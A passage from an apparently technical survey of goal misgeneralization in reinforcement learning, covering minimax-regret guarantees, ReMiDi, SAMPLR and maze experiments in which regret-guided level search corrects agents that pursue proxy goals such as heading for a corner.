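Abdel Sadek and colleagues also prove the converse, that a policy within ε of the best return on every possible distribution must be within ε of minimax regret. A designer who wants protection against every possible shift therefore has to aim for minimax regret, although another training method might happen to find a policy that achieves it.

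The extra protection from minimax regret takes more effort to achieve, because getting within 0.02 of the best return in every maze is much harder than getting within 0.02 of the best average. A policy that meets the condition of Theorem 2 already has almost no regret in any level, so it naturally does well on any mixture of levels. The theorem shows that minimax regret is a suitable target, but it doesn't show whether training can reach it.

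The maximin rule does not give the same protection, because it ranks all policies equally if even one maze has walled-off cheese, as described in the background section.

### The guarantee covers missing skills as well

Theorem 2 mentions the proxy goal in its statement, but its proof doesn't use the proxy goal, β or *C*. The proof uses only the fact that regret is at most ε in every level, which rules out any larger loss, whatever its cause. The theorem therefore applies equally to the corner-goer and to the poor navigator from the background section.

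This means the designer does not have to guess which proxy goals an agent might acquire. But it also means that neither the theorem nor regret itself can be used to tell whether an agent failed because it pursued a proxy goal or because it lacked capability. If the level space contained no distinguishing levels, the adversary would find only capability failures, and the theorem would still apply.

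An agent that meets the condition may still have a proxy goal, provided that pursuing it lowers the agent's return by less than ε in every level. For example, a mouse might always make a short detour past the corner on its way to the cheese. The theorem also concerns only behaviour, as does the definition of goal misgeneralization that Shah and colleagues use, so it treats two agents with different goals as equivalent if they act alike throughout the level space.

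### The level space and the reward

Theorem 2 covers only distributions over the level space. If the designer fixes the cheese in the corner, every maze in the level space is non-distinguishing. A policy of heading for the corner then has no regret, so it counts as a minimax regret policy. The theorem still holds, but it guarantees nothing about how the agent will behave if the cheese is moved.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that the agent can train in distinguishing levels once the adversary finds them, which they consider realistic where a simulator or a learned model can generate a very wide range of situations. They do not assume that anyone knows the proxy goal or can recognize distinguishing levels beforehand. If every available level is non-distinguishing, they suggest other approaches, such as an agent that notices when a situation is unfamiliar and asks an expert what to do.

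The argument also depends on the reward function expressing the intended goal correctly in distinguishing levels. These levels are unusual by definition, so a designer is least likely to have checked the reward there. Suppose that a programming mistake rewards the mouse for touching a picture of cheese on the wall in a few mazes. A mouse that pursues only real cheese has high regret in a maze where it can reach the picture but not the cheese. A regret-seeking adversary will present that maze repeatedly until the mouse learns to go for pictures. Ordinary training would rarely have included the maze, so the mistake might have had no effect.

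The adversary thus enforces the written reward, including any errors in it, more thoroughly than random sampling does. Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge the problem and suggest that future methods could treat the intended goal as uncertain in rare levels. A high-regret level may therefore be evidence of a mistake in the reward function instead of a fault in the agent, which is another reason to watch what the agent does there.

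### How good the adversary has to be

In its basic form, the theorem assumes that the adversary finds the worst level for every policy. A real adversary will not, so Abdel Sadek and colleagues extend the result to an imperfect one. Suppose the agent's average regret on the adversary's current levels is within ε of the smallest possible, and the adversary's levels are within δ of the worst it could have chosen. The agent's loss in deployment is then at most

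ε + δ

If ε is 0.02 and δ is 0.03, the agent loses at most 0.05. A slightly imperfect adversary therefore does little harm.

If the adversary misses the distinguishing levels altogether, the guarantee is too weak to be useful. Suppose it presents only mazes with cheese in the corner. An agent that always goes to the corner has no regret in any of them, so ε is 0. But its regret in a distinguishing maze is above 0.8, so δ is also above 0.8. The adversary therefore has to find the levels that the designer could not list.

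A tester can't calculate δ from the training records alone, because the calculation requires knowing the agent's largest regret. If regret is low on all the adversary's levels, the agent may be good, or it may be faulty and the search poor. Planting a known fault in an agent and checking whether the search finds it can give the tester some idea of which explanation is right.

Researchers do not yet know how to ensure that training meets the condition. In 2026, Mead and colleagues still described the guarantee as depending on the agent and the adversary reaching a Nash equilibrium. The convergence proof by Monette and colleagues only partly removes this dependence. It covers a fixed, finite set of levels, so it does not apply to a distinguishing level outside the set. Theorem 2 also requires a policy close to the best of all policies, not just one that small changes would barely improve. An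 agent that heads for the corner could satisfy the weaker condition if small changes to its behaviour almost never lead it to the cheese.

The practical version of Monette and colleagues' regret-based method still did much better than the alternatives when they tested each agent on the solvable mazes it handled worst. The program could calculate regret exactly in these mazes.

### Regret that no policy can remove

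The proof of Theorem 2 depends on the agent being able to see which level it is in. Many agents cannot, for instance because they see only the squares around them. Beukman and colleagues use a pair of T-shaped mazes to show what can go wrong. The goal is on the left in one maze and on the right in the other, but the agent cannot see it, so the mazes look identical. The agent receives a reward of 1 for turning the correct way and −1 for turning the wrong way.

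If the agent turns left with probability *p*, its expected return is 2*p* − 1 in the left-hand maze and 1 − 2*p* in the right-hand one. The best possible return in either maze is 1, so its regret is 2 − 2*p* in the left-hand maze and 2*p* in the right-hand one. The larger of these is smallest at *p* = 1/2, where both are 1, so no policy can reduce the largest regret below 1. Regret that remains however well the agent plays is called irreducible regret.

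Suppose the level space also contains ordinary mazes, where reaching the goal earns 0.9 and failing earns 0. Regret in an ordinary maze cannot exceed 0.9. An agent that guesses at random in the T-mazes therefore minimizes its maximum regret, even if it fails every ordinary maze. A perfect adversary presents each of the two T-mazes half the time and gains nothing by presenting any other level. Beukman and colleagues call this regret stagnation.

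A search for faults stalls in the same way. An agent that heads for the corner in ordinary mazes has a serious fault, with regret of up to 0.9 in those mazes. The adversary misses this fault because it chooses the T-mazes, where regret is 1.

A third theorem by Abdel Sadek and colleagues extends their guarantee to agents with limited observations. The agent's loss in deployment, compared with the best policy that has the same limited observations, is at most ε + *g*, where *g* is the minimax regret minus the smallest achievable average regret on the deployment levels. If deployment consists of ordinary mazes that one policy can solve perfectly, *g* is 1 − 0 = 1. No agent can lose more than 0.9 in those mazes, so the guarantee rules nothing out. It is useful only when the deployment levels have nearly as much irreducible regret as the worst levels the adversary can construct.

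Hidden information does not always cause irreducible regret. *Hilbert States for Decision-Making under Partial Observability* (2026), which studies decisions in general, shows that an agent making a single choice can avoid regret entirely if and only if one action is optimal in every state consistent with what it has seen. Irreducible regret arises when those states require conflicting actions, as in the T-mazes. A mouse that cannot see the colour of the walls incurs no regret from this, because colour does not affect the route.

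This may be why regret stagnation has rarely been a problem in the usual test environments, where a single policy can do well in most levels. Beukman and colleagues also suggest that inaccurate regret estimates have partly hidden the problem. If so, better estimates could make stagnation more common.

### ReMiDi: setting the blocking levels aside

Beukman and colleagues propose a stricter objective, which they call Bayesian level-perfect minimax regret, and an algorithm for it called ReMiDi, short for Refining Minimax Regret Distributions. The algorithm works in stages:

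1. The agent and the adversary train as usual until they reach an equilibrium. In practice, they train for a fixed number of rounds.
2. The program sets aside the levels that the adversary has been presenting. It also fixes the agent's behaviour in every situation that can arise in those levels. A situation here means everything the agent has observed and done so far in the episode.
3. A new adversary searches the remaining levels for high regret. The agent learns only in situations that do not arise in the levels set aside.
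4. The program repeats steps 2 and 3 until it has used every level, or for as many stages as the researchers can afford.

At equilibrium, each stage leaves regret in the earlier levels unchanged, so the agent remains a minimax regret policy. Its largest regret in the remaining levels can fall but cannot rise, because the agent can always keep its previous policy. In the example, the first stage teaches the agent to guess in the T-mazes. The second stage searches the ordinary mazes, where it can detect an agent that heads for the corner.

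Applying minimax regret afresh in every situation the agent reaches can destroy the overall guarantee. In an example from Beukman and colleagues, the agent bets $100 on which of two levels it is in, after receiving a clue that is right 99% of the time in either level. If it follows the clue, it gains $98 on average, and its regret is $2. If it applies minimax regret afresh after receiving the clue, it has to bet at random, because both levels are still possible and only a random bet limits its largest regret. Its average gain is then $0 and its regret is $100. ReMiDi avoids this by changing behaviour only in situations that earlier stages never reached.

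The experiments comparing ReMiDi with Robust PLR used exact regret wherever it could be calculated. In one game, the agent must choose the correct lever out of 64. If it can see which lever is correct, it receives 1 for choosing it and −1 for choosing any other. If it cannot, the rewards are 10 and −10. Guessing in the hidden version gives an average return of about −9.7 and a regret of about 19.7, while regret in the visible version can never exceed 2. Robust PLR trained almost entirely on the hidden version, and its agent chose roughly at random even when the answer was visible. ReMiDi's agent did just as well on the hidden version, with a success rate of about 1 in 64, and chose correctly every time it could see the answer.

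In a second experiment, half of the randomly generated levels were T-mazes and half were ordinary mazes. Robust PLR again trained almost entirely on the T-mazes and did poorly on ordinary test mazes, while ReMiDi moved on to ordinary mazes and solved more of them. ReMiDi also did better in the blindfold experiment, although Robust PLR's agents still solved many test mazes.

The last experiment used four simulated robots. In some levels, the robot had to walk forward while disturbances altered its movements. In others, it had to guess the direction of an arbitrary movement, for a reward of 10,000 or −10,000. The table shows the average return over ten runs for walking without disturbances after training.

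| Robot | Robust PLR | Search for low return | ReMiDi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | −50 | −49 | 257 |
| Half-cheetah | −19 | −16 | 321 |
| Hopper | 67 | 86 | 193 |
| Walker | 126 | 148 | 344 |

The differences are large, but Beukman and colleagues designed these environments to contain a lot of irreducible regret. ReMiDi also has to determine whether a situation could have arisen in an earlier level. The program could check this exactly because the environments were deterministic, but in other environments it would need a learned estimate. The experiments measured skill, so they show that ReMiDi keeps the search from stagnating but not that it finds proxy goals. ReMiDi could also miss a proxy goal if the level that would distinguish it from the true goal looks the same as one already set aside, until it is too late for the agent to change course.

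### A search can teach the wrong odds

Hidden information causes a further problem even if the adversary keeps presenting every kind of level. *Grounding Aleatoric Uncertainty for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Jiang, Dennis and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a self-driving car on roads that occasionally have invisible ice. A search for hard levels may choose icy roads far more often than they occur. The car then learns that ice is common and drives slowly in good weather.

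Changing how often levels occur does no harm if the agent can tell them apart. A mouse that can see the cheese does not need to know how often the cheese is in the corner. These frequencies matter only when the agent has to act on a fact that it cannot observe or infer.

The researchers demonstrated this with a game in which the agent crosses up to eight rooms and then eats either an apple or a banana. Only one is correct, and the agent cannot tell which. A correct apple earns 3 and a correct banana earns 10. The apple is correct in 70% of levels, so always eating the apple earns 2.1 on average (0.7 × 3), and always eating the banana earns 3 (0.3 × 10). Always eating the apple is better only if the apple is correct in more than 10/13 of levels (about 77%).

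An adversary that seeks high regret changes these odds. If the agent always eats the banana, its regret is 3 when the apple is correct and zero when the banana is. The adversary therefore presents levels where the apple is correct until the agent switches to apples. Levels where the banana is correct then have a regret of 10, so the adversary switches to those. Even at equilibrium, the agent would eat the apple 23% of the time and earn about 2.8 on average under the original odds, less than the 3 it could earn by always choosing the banana.

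In the experiment, the share of levels where apples were correct varied widely under Robust PLR, which did worse than domain randomization. The best results came from a version of Robust PLR that could choose the rooms but had to keep apples correct in 70% of levels. Taking the hidden fact, whether apples were correct, out of the adversary's control was enough because it affected only the reward at the end.

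Ice affects the whole drive, so practising on icy roads is useful even if they are rare. For such cases, Jiang and colleagues developed SAMPLR, which lets the adversary choose icy levels but corrects what the agent learns from them. At each step, SAMPLR calculates the probability of ice from the true odds of ice and what the agent has experienced so far. It then redraws the hidden ice with that probability in a second copy of the simulator, and the agent learns from the result of its action there. If the car has already skidded several times, the redrawn road is more likely to have ice. The method requires the true odds and a simulator that can be reset to any state.

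SAMPLR was tested in the car-racing game, with invisible ice covering an average of about 6% of the track during training. The table shows average returns on the Formula 1 tracks over ten runs. The "fixed odds" column shows results for Robust PLR without control over the ice.

| Ice on the test tracks | Domain randomization | Robust PLR | Robust PLR, fixed odds | SAMPLR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As in training | 581 | 543 | 618 | 616 |
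| 20% | 332 | 323 | 363 | 393 |
| 40% | 95 | 43 | 75 | 195 |
| 60% | −76 | −115 | −79 | −1 |
| 80% | −131 | −151 | −139 | −111 |

SAMPLR did as well as the best alternative at realistic levels of ice, and its lead was statistically significant at 40% ice and above. Unexpectedly, Robust PLR trained its agents on less ice than domain randomization did. Returns are higher on dry tracks, so regret can be higher there, and the search favoured those tracks. The direction of the distortion can therefore be hard to predict.

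SAMPLR does not solve regret stagnation. Beukman and colleagues point out that it assumes the adversary still presents every level that can occur in deployment, which an adversary stuck on T-mazes does not do.

Both problems mean that some high-regret levels reveal neither a missing skill nor a wrong goal. An agent that skids on invisible ice has high regret compared with a driver who knew where the ice was, but driving at normal speed may have been the right decision given the odds of ice. Before counting a high-regret level as a failure, a tester has to check whether the agent could have chosen better given what it had observed.

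## Three maze tasks with a known proxy goal

The guarantee in the previous section assumes an adversary that finds distinguishing levels however rare they are. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested how close existing methods come to doing this. They built three maze tasks, each with a proxy goal chosen beforehand, and varied how often the training levels distinguished that goal from the intended one. They compared ordinary training with regret-based training. This is the most direct test so far of whether a regret-guided search finds and corrects agents that pursue the wrong goal.

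### The tasks

All three tasks use a 13 by 13 grid in which each square has a 25% chance of being a wall. The mouse sees the whole maze, so hidden information can't cause irreducible regret. Episodes last at most 128 steps, and the discount factor is 0.999, which makes short routes slightly more valuable than long ones.

In Cheese in the Corner, the mouse gets a reward of 1 for reaching the cheese, which ends the episode. The proxy goal is to reach the top left corner. Ordinary levels have the cheese in that corner, while distinguishing levels have it on a random open square.

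Cheese on a Dish adds a dish to the maze, and the proxy goal is to reach the dish. In ordinary levels the cheese is on the dish, and in distinguishing levels the generator places them separately. Touching either object ends the episode, so a mouse that goes to the dish first can't get the cheese. The mouse observes the maze as a stack of grids of zeros and ones, each marking where something is. The researchers made the dish more conspicuous by marking it in six identical grids, compared with one for the cheese.

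In Keys and Chests, the mouse picks up keys and uses one for each chest it opens. Each chest earns a reward of 1 and keys earn nothing. Ordinary levels have 3 keys and 10 chests, so it makes sense to collect every key. Distinguishing levels have 10 keys and 3 chests, so most keys are useless and long detours to collect them waste time. The proxy goal is to collect keys for their own sake.

Langosco and colleagues had used earlier versions of all three tasks. Their keys and chests task had twice as many chests as keys in training and twice as many keys as chests in the test. The agent routinely collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests, although this lowered its discounted return. Abdel Sadek and colleagues therefore had good reason to expect these proxy goals before they trained any agents.

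### Making the distinguishing levels rare

For each task, the researchers wrote one generator for ordinary levels and another for distinguishing ones, and drew training levels from a mixture of the two. The share of distinguishing levels ranged from 0.001% to 10%, with 0% and 100% as reference points. They tested each trained agent on 256 levels from the distinguishing generator alone. (Some of these levels are unsolvable, so even a perfect agent would not get the full return on average.)

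When the share of distinguishing levels is smallest, an agent has very little to learn from. With domain randomization, 200 million training steps cover about 1.6 million levels. Only about 16 of these are distinguishing at a share of 0.001%, compared with about 156,000 at 10%.

The researchers compared domain randomization with Robust PLR, which replays stored levels, and ACCEL, which also edits them. Both replay methods drew their new levels from the same mixture as domain randomization. In the main experiments, ACCEL's edits could add or remove walls and move the mouse, but not move the cheese or the dish. In Keys and Chests, they could also move a key or a chest, but not change how many there were. ACCEL could therefore alter copies of a distinguishing level, but not turn an ordinary level into a distinguishing one.

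Each replay method ran with two regret estimators. Both subtract the agent's latest average return in a level from a target, but they use different targets:

sampled estimate = highest return the agent has ever achieved in the level − latest average return

exact estimate = highest return any policy could achieve in the level − latest average return

The sampled estimate resembles MaxMC, except that it uses the agent's actual returns instead of its predictions. The estimate therefore no longer falls below zero when the mouse wrongly expects a reward in the corner. But it is still zero if the mouse has never reached the cheese in a level.

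The exact estimate needs a program that solves each level. In the corner task, the program finds the shortest route to the cheese. If the route takes *d* steps, the best possible return is 0.999^(*d*−1), which is about 0.98 for 20 steps. If there is no route, the best return is 0. In the dish task, the program treats a separate dish as an obstacle, because touching it ends the episode.

Keys and Chests is harder to solve because the program also has to find the best order to visit the objects. The mouse can open at most three chests in either kind of level. There are 720 ways to choose and order three of the ten plentiful objects, 6 ways to order the three scarce ones, and 5 ways to interleave keys and chests so that the mouse always has a key when it needs one. The program calculates the return of each of the 720 × 6 × 5 = 21,600 sequences and takes the highest. Few practical tasks allow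 an exact solution like this. The researchers included it to simulate a better estimator than current UED methods have.

### How rare is too rare

Agents trained with domain randomization pursued the intended goal in the test only when distinguishing levels were fairly common. The table shows roughly what share was needed.

| Task | Training runs per setting | Training steps | Share domain randomization needed |
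|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the Corner | 8 | 200 million | 10% |
| Cheese on a Dish | 3 | 200 million | 1% |
| Keys and Chests | 5 | 400 million | 10% |

Theorem 1 in the previous section showed only that training on an average can produce an agent with the proxy goal when distinguishing levels are rare, and in these tasks it did produce one. Langosco and colleagues had found that moving the coin in 2% of CoinRun levels helped greatly, but they had not tried smaller shares, and 2% would not have been enough in two of these three tasks.

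Regret-based training usually needed far fewer distinguishing levels than domain randomization. In the corner task, all four combinations of method and estimator succeeded with a 1% share of distinguishing levels, while domain randomization failed at that share. Some combinations also succeeded at lower shares. ACCEL with exact regret succeeded in all three tasks at every positive share, including 0.001%. Robust PLR with the sampled estimate was generally the least robust combination.

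The exception was in Keys and Chests, where ACCEL with the sampled estimate did worse than domain randomization, which involves no search.

### How the search makes rare levels common

Suppose the mouse has learned to go to the corner, and one new level in 100,000 has the cheese somewhere else. The mouse's regret is almost zero in ordinary levels. In a level with the cheese elsewhere, its exact regret is usually close to 1, so the level enters the buffer near the top of the ranking.

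The buffer holds 4,096 levels, so a single distinguishing level makes up 0.024% of it, 24 times the share of such levels among new ones. The program also replays high-ranking levels more often, so the mouse practises on the distinguishing level until its regret there falls.

ACCEL also makes copies of high-scoring mazes, each with 12 small changes to the walls or the mouse's starting position. The cheese stays where it was, so a mouse that goes to the corner usually fails in the copy too. The copy then gets a high score and can be copied in turn. Copies of a few mazes found by chance can therefore fill much of the buffer.

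During training, the researchers recorded what share of the adversary's levels were distinguishing. This share was higher than in the underlying mixture for every combination except those using the sampled estimate in Keys and Chests. But it fell as the underlying share fell, and each method's agents pursued the proxy goal when the underlying share was low enough. These adversaries depended on the levels the generator had produced, unlike the theorem's adversary, which can choose any level in the level space.

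The search also takes extra computing time. For every batch of training steps, Robust PLR simulates about two more batches to score new levels, while ACCEL simulates one for new levels and one for edited levels. Both methods simulate about three times as many steps as domain randomization for the same amount of training. On a single A100 graphics processor, a run in the corner or dish task took about 80 minutes instead of 40, and a run in Keys and Chests took about 110 minutes instead of 60.

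### Why the sampled estimate failed with keys and chests

The sampled estimate depends on accidental successes, which are much rarer here than in the corner task because a mouse is unlikely to open all three chests in a maze by chance. Suppose a mouse obsessed with keys opens 0.9 chests on average in a distinguishing level and has never opened more than one. Ignoring discounting, its true regret is 3 − 0.9 = 2.1, but the sampled estimate is 1 − 0.9 = 0.1. In an ordinary level with ten chests, the same mouse might average 2.5 and have once opened three, which gives an estimate of 3 − 2.5 = 0.5. The program then ranks the ordinary level higher, although the mouse's true regret there is about a quarter as large.

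Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest that ACCEL's ability to edit levels made the problem worse, because editing produces more of the wrong levels when the scores are wrong. Robust PLR, which can't edit levels, was affected less. They propose training a separate network to estimate the best possible return, as PAIRED does with its antagonist, or using the agent's own predictions as well as its results. ACCEL succeeded in the same task with the exact solver, so the failure came from the score rather than from how the search produced levels.

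### Checking that the failures concerned goals

A poor navigator would also get a low return in the test, so the researchers measured the trained agents' return on ordinary levels to see whether the agents were competent there. They also measured the return the agents would have received in distinguishing levels if the reward had been for the proxy goal. They never used this proxy reward in training.

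In the corner task, the extra score separates the two faulty agents from the background section. In a distinguishing level, the three agents would typically do as follows:

| Agent | Return for reaching the cheese | Return for reaching the corner |
|---|---|---|
| Goal-following agent | High | Low, unless the corner is on its way |
| Corner-goer | Low | High |
| Poor navigator | Low | Low |

In the corner and dish tasks, agents from every training method had high returns on ordinary levels, whatever the share of distinguishing levels. Across settings, proxy return was higher where true return was lower. The agents that failed were still skilled enough to reach the corner or the dish, and went there. These failures were cases of goal misgeneralization, and regret-based training made them less common.

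The evidence is weaker in Keys and Chests. The researchers found the proxy goal difficult to define, because even an agent that wants only chests has to collect some keys, and may save time by picking up several at once. They used the average number of keys the mouse was carrying as a substitute. Since the distinguishing levels have only three chests, a mouse carrying more than three keys has collected more than it can use. But a mouse that has trouble reaching chests would also accumulate keys, especially in a maze with ten of them. The measure therefore distinguishes an excessive interest in keys from difficulty with chests less cleanly than the corner score distinguishes going to the corner from poor navigation.

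Ordinary levels are also a limited test of skill. An agent that has only ever found cheese in the corner has shown that it can get to the corner from anywhere in the maze, but not that it can navigate equally well to a square in the middle. This difference matters under Shah and colleagues' stricter definition of goal misgeneralization. Training the failed agents further on distinguishing levels would help show whether they already had the broader skill. If they learned much faster than untrained agents, they probably had most of it.

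The check depends on proxies that the researchers named in advance. An agent that had learned to go to the square furthest from its starting point, for example, would have scored badly on both the cheese and the corner, and the researchers would have counted it as unskilled. The object tests in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* are broader and can reveal preferences that a single proxy score would miss, but people still have to choose the objects.

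### Making one goal easier to notice

The six grids that mark the dish gave the proxy goal a built-in advantage. The cheese and the dish are otherwise symmetrical, since they are always in the same place in ordinary levels and the mouse could learn to follow either. Abdel Sadek and colleagues varied the number of grids to examine this advantage.

When the dish had one grid, like the cheese, all the methods were somewhat robust, including domain randomization at small shares of distinguishing levels. With more grids for the dish, domain randomization became much more likely to produce a mouse that went to the dish, while the regret-based methods performed about the same. The share of distinguishing levels that the adversary selected also stayed roughly constant.

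This fits the way regret works, since the score depends on how much return the mouse loses, and a mouse that goes to the dish loses the same amount whether it relies on one grid or six. However, the thresholds in the earlier table partly reflect how the researchers chose to display the objects. The 1% figure for the dish task, for example, describes one proxy goal at one level of prominence, so a designer cannot use it as a safe minimum in other environments.

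### Letting the edits move the cheese

In the main experiments, ACCEL could not turn an ordinary level into a distinguishing one, so at a share of 0% it had no distinguishing levels to copy. The researchers tried three other edit distributions that could move the cheese. Two of them placed it with the same odds as the training mixture. At a share of 1%, for example, these two put it on a random square 1% of the time and in the corner 99% of the time. The third always chose a random square, whatever the mixture.

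For the corner task at a share of 1%, the table gives the approximate chance that an edited level has its cheese away from the corner. The percentages follow from the rules for each version.

| What the 12 edits do to the cheese | If it was in the corner before | If it was elsewhere before |
|---|---|---|
| Never move it (main experiments) | 0% | 100% |
| Each has a 1 in 12 chance of placing it again, using the mixture's odds | 0.6% | 36% |
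| The last one always places it again, using the mixture's odds | 1% | 1% |
| The last one always moves it to a random square | 99% | 99% |

The version that always repositions the cheese using the mixture's odds did worse than the main version, and the version with a 1 in 12 chance of repositioning it per edit fell in between. Always repositioning the cheese can create distinguishing levels, but when it edits an existing one, it almost always moves the cheese back to the corner, so the level no longer distinguishes. When distinguishing levels are rare, preserving them while changing other things is therefore more useful than having a small chance of making new ones.

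Moving the cheese to a random square worked at every share of distinguishing levels, including 0%. In that case the buffer filled with distinguishing levels under either estimator, even though the generator never produced any. In Keys and Chests, the equivalent edit set the level to one of the two combinations of keys and chests with equal probability.

A search can thus correct a wrong goal even if nothing in the original training levels exposes it, as long as its edits can change the right feature. But the researchers wrote this version to move the cheese in every round of editing, and someone who did not suspect the corner would have had no reason to do that. If the cheese were one of a thousand features and each round changed 12 at random, only about 1 round in 83 would move it. That might still be often enough, since one success can produce many copies, but the researchers did not test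 this.

A designer who can put the cheese on any square could more simply randomize its position in every level and use domain randomization. This is the 100% setting, and it needs no adversary. The rare distinguishing levels in these experiments represent a harder situation, where a task has so many features that nobody knows which ones need to vary more.

### More training and nearby cheese

The researchers tested whether domain randomization would catch up if it trained for longer, since more steps mean more distinguishing levels. They used the dish task, where it had been most successful. They extended domain randomization from 200 million steps to 1,500 million and the regret-based methods to 500 million.

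At a share of 0.1%, domain randomization gradually stopped producing the wrong behaviour after the first 200 million steps. The smaller the share, the less the extra training helped. Even after 1,500 million steps, domain randomization had not matched the level most of the regret-based methods reached within 200 million. At the speeds given above, 1,500 million steps would take about five hours, compared with 80 minutes for a regret-based run. The search therefore more than makes up for the computing time it adds, at least in this task.

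In another experiment, the distinguishing levels were less informative. The generator placed the cheese only within a square region around the top left corner, and the researchers varied the region's size. They tested the agents with the cheese anywhere in the maze. Domain randomization did badly for every region size they tried. The regret-based methods again selected more of the distinguishing levels, and in some cases this was enough that the mouse went to the cheese even in parts of the maze where the cheese had never appeared in training.

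This is close to the manual experiment by Langosco and colleagues, in which a maze agent kept using location as a cue until the region was quite large. An automatic search can get more out of a limited set of variations, but not reliably enough for the designer to ignore how wide that set is.

### Blind spots

Average return can hide particular positions where an agent still fails. To look for them, the researchers made 122 levels from one maze layout, with the mouse starting in the same place and the cheese on a different square each time. For each combination of training method and share, they tested one saved agent from the first of the eight training runs.

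Agents trained with better methods or larger shares handled more cheese positions, but some still had blind spots, meaning squares where the mouse reliably did badly if the cheese was there. A single blind spot makes an agent's largest regret high, so these agents did not meet the condition in Theorem 2, even if their average return was good.

One possible cause is that ACCEL's main version copies levels without moving the cheese. At a share of 0.001%, the generator produces only about 16 distinguishing levels in a whole run. However many copies ACCEL makes, the mouse trains with the cheese on at most about 16 squares besides the corner, out of roughly 127 open squares in a typical maze, and has to generalize to the rest. Robust PLR has the same limit, because it can only replay the distinguishing levels that the generator produces.

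Checking every position in one maze took only 122 levels because the researchers knew that the cheese's position was the relevant feature. Without that knowledge, a tester would have to search for the blind spots. A test on 256 random levels could easily miss a fault that appears only when the cheese is on one or two squares.

### Searching for low return instead

Abdel Sadek and colleagues also tested whether a simpler score would work in the corner task and in Keys and Chests. They kept Robust PLR and two versions of ACCEL but replaced the regret estimate with the negative of the agent's latest average return, so the adversary prioritized levels where the agent scored worst.

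The resulting agents failed on distinguishing levels and did badly on ordinary ones too. The buffers quickly filled with levels where the agent's return was 0. In the corner task, about 80% of the levels in the buffer were unsolvable in most settings, but only about half were unsolvable when distinguishing levels were most common.

Before any selection, the cheese was out of reach in 18% of levels with cheese in the corner and 7% of levels with cheese on a random square. The corner is easier to block because it has only two neighbouring squares. Both are walls in 1 maze in 16, while all four neighbours of a square in the middle are walls in 1 maze in 256.

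The researchers suspect that training failed mainly because the agents almost never received a reward to learn from. Solvable levels cause the same problem if they are too hard for an untrained agent. The regret-based adversaries, by contrast, soon dropped the unsolvable levels from their buffers.

These agents had a capability failure, since many could not reach the corner reliably enough to do well even when the cheese was there. Searching for low return kept the agents from learning the skills that would have made a wrong goal visible, so it neither revealed the proxy goal nor removed it.

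### What the program did and what the researchers did

Proposing altered levels is one of the four tasks in the probe step, and the program did most of it. It sampled mazes, stored the useful ones and, with ACCEL, edited them. But the levels that mattered had the cheese somewhere other than the corner, and the program could produce them only because the researchers had written a generator or an edit that put it there.

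The program also detected failure by estimating regret. The sampled estimate required no special knowledge of the task and worked in two of the three tasks. Estimating regret reliably required a solver that the researchers had written for each task.

The adversary also largely automated the choice of how much to randomize. In the manual loop, a researcher who suspects that the mouse has learned to go to the corner has to choose whether to move the cheese in 2% of levels or in 10%. Here the adversary selected more levels with the cheese elsewhere as long as the mouse did badly in them. The researchers still had to decide which features could vary.

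The researchers did the remaining step, identifying the feature responsible, themselves before training began. They took the three proxy goals from earlier work and wrote a reward function or another measure for each. Even counting the distinguishing levels in the buffer relied on knowing the proxy goal. For the corner task, for example, the program checked whether the cheese was in the corner.

A program might also help with this by comparing the levels in the buffer with newly generated ones. If 0.1% of new mazes but 20% of stored mazes had the cheese away from the corner, the cheese's position would stand out, even to someone who had never thought of the corner as a goal. Abdel Sadek and colleagues did not try this, and it would work less well in some tasks. In the dish task, the cheese and the dish are each on a random square in both new and stored levels. Comparing one feature at a time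 would reveal nothing, because the levels differ only in whether the two objects are in the same place.

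## What the scores miss: learnability and estimated regret

ACCEL's failure in Keys and Chests showed that a regret-guided search without an exact solver is limited by the accuracy of its regret estimate. Several studies since 2024 have measured how the common estimators behave or proposed replacements. They all judged agents by task performance, and none tested which goal an agent was pursuing when it failed. The scores' behavior for an agent with a proxy goal therefore has to be inferred from their formulas.

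### What the common estimators track

Rutherford and colleagues examined positive value loss and MaxMC in JaxNav, a simulator in which a wheeled robot drives to a goal and senses nearby obstacles with a laser. They took the best agent that PLR had trained with MaxMC and collected 2,500 random levels on which its success rates were spread evenly from 0 to 1. They compared each level's score with the agent's success rate on that level.

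In a solvable level where success earns 1 and failure earns 0, an agent with success rate *p* has a regret of about 1 − *p*. A good estimate of regret should therefore fall as the success rate rises, but MaxMC rose slightly. Positive value loss tended to be a little higher in levels the agent solved only sometimes, but it varied so much that many mastered levels scored just as high.

The researchers suspect that the agent's predictions of return cause the problem, since both formulas rely on them. A robot that senses only nearby walls cannot predict well whether it will reach a distant goal, and its errors directly affect the score.

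Obando-Ceron, Mayor and colleagues (2026), in *Training Stability Under Adaptive Curricula*, found a different mismatch in Kinetix, a large collection of simulated physics tasks. In the most complex tasks, the agent's predictions became worse at ranking good outcomes above bad ones. PLR kept giving these tasks a high positive value loss, although the agent rarely solved them. The error therefore favoured levels the agent was barely learning from, rather than levels it had mastered, as in JaxNav. A tester cannot correct for the error by assuming it always has the same bias.

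Obando-Ceron and colleagues then limited the size of the network's weights and changed how it predicts return, without changing the rules for selecting levels. Performance improved under PLR, ACCEL and a third method that uses learnability. The improvement suggests that a level's score can depend on the condition of the agent's network as well as on the level, though it does not prove that bad predictions caused the poor results.

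### Training on half-solved levels

Rutherford and colleagues propose scoring levels by their learnability instead:

learnability = *p*(1 − *p*)

Learnability is *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the agent's success rate. It is 0.25 at a success rate of 50%, 0.09 at 10% or 90%, and 0 if the agent always fails or always succeeds. The factor *p* is the chance that an attempt gives the agent a success to learn from, and 1 − *p* is how much its success rate could still improve. Their product is also the variance of a yes-or-no outcome, so it measures how inconsistent the agent is.

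Their algorithm, Sampling for Learnability (SFL), repeats three steps. The numbers are the JaxNav settings.

1. The program generates 5,000 random levels, and the agent plays each for 2,000 steps without training.
2. The program calculates the agent's success rate in each level and keeps the 100 levels with the highest learnability.
3. The agent trains on levels from this list for 50 updates, after which the program discards the list and starts again.

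Because SFL rebuilds the list so often, its scores don't go out of date as they do in a PLR buffer. The extra attempts add little time on a simulator that runs thousands of levels in parallel. A JaxNav run took 46 minutes with SFL, compared with 42 for domain randomization and 84 for Robust PLR.

The researchers also measured the agent's true success rate in the levels that each method had stored. The table shows averages over training.

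| Levels | Mean learnability | Mean success rate |
|---|---|---|
| PLR buffer, positive value loss | 0.01 | 85% |
| PLR buffer, MaxMC | 0.02 | 84% |
| ACCEL buffer, positive value loss | 0.01 | 94% |
| ACCEL buffer, MaxMC | 0.01 | 97% |
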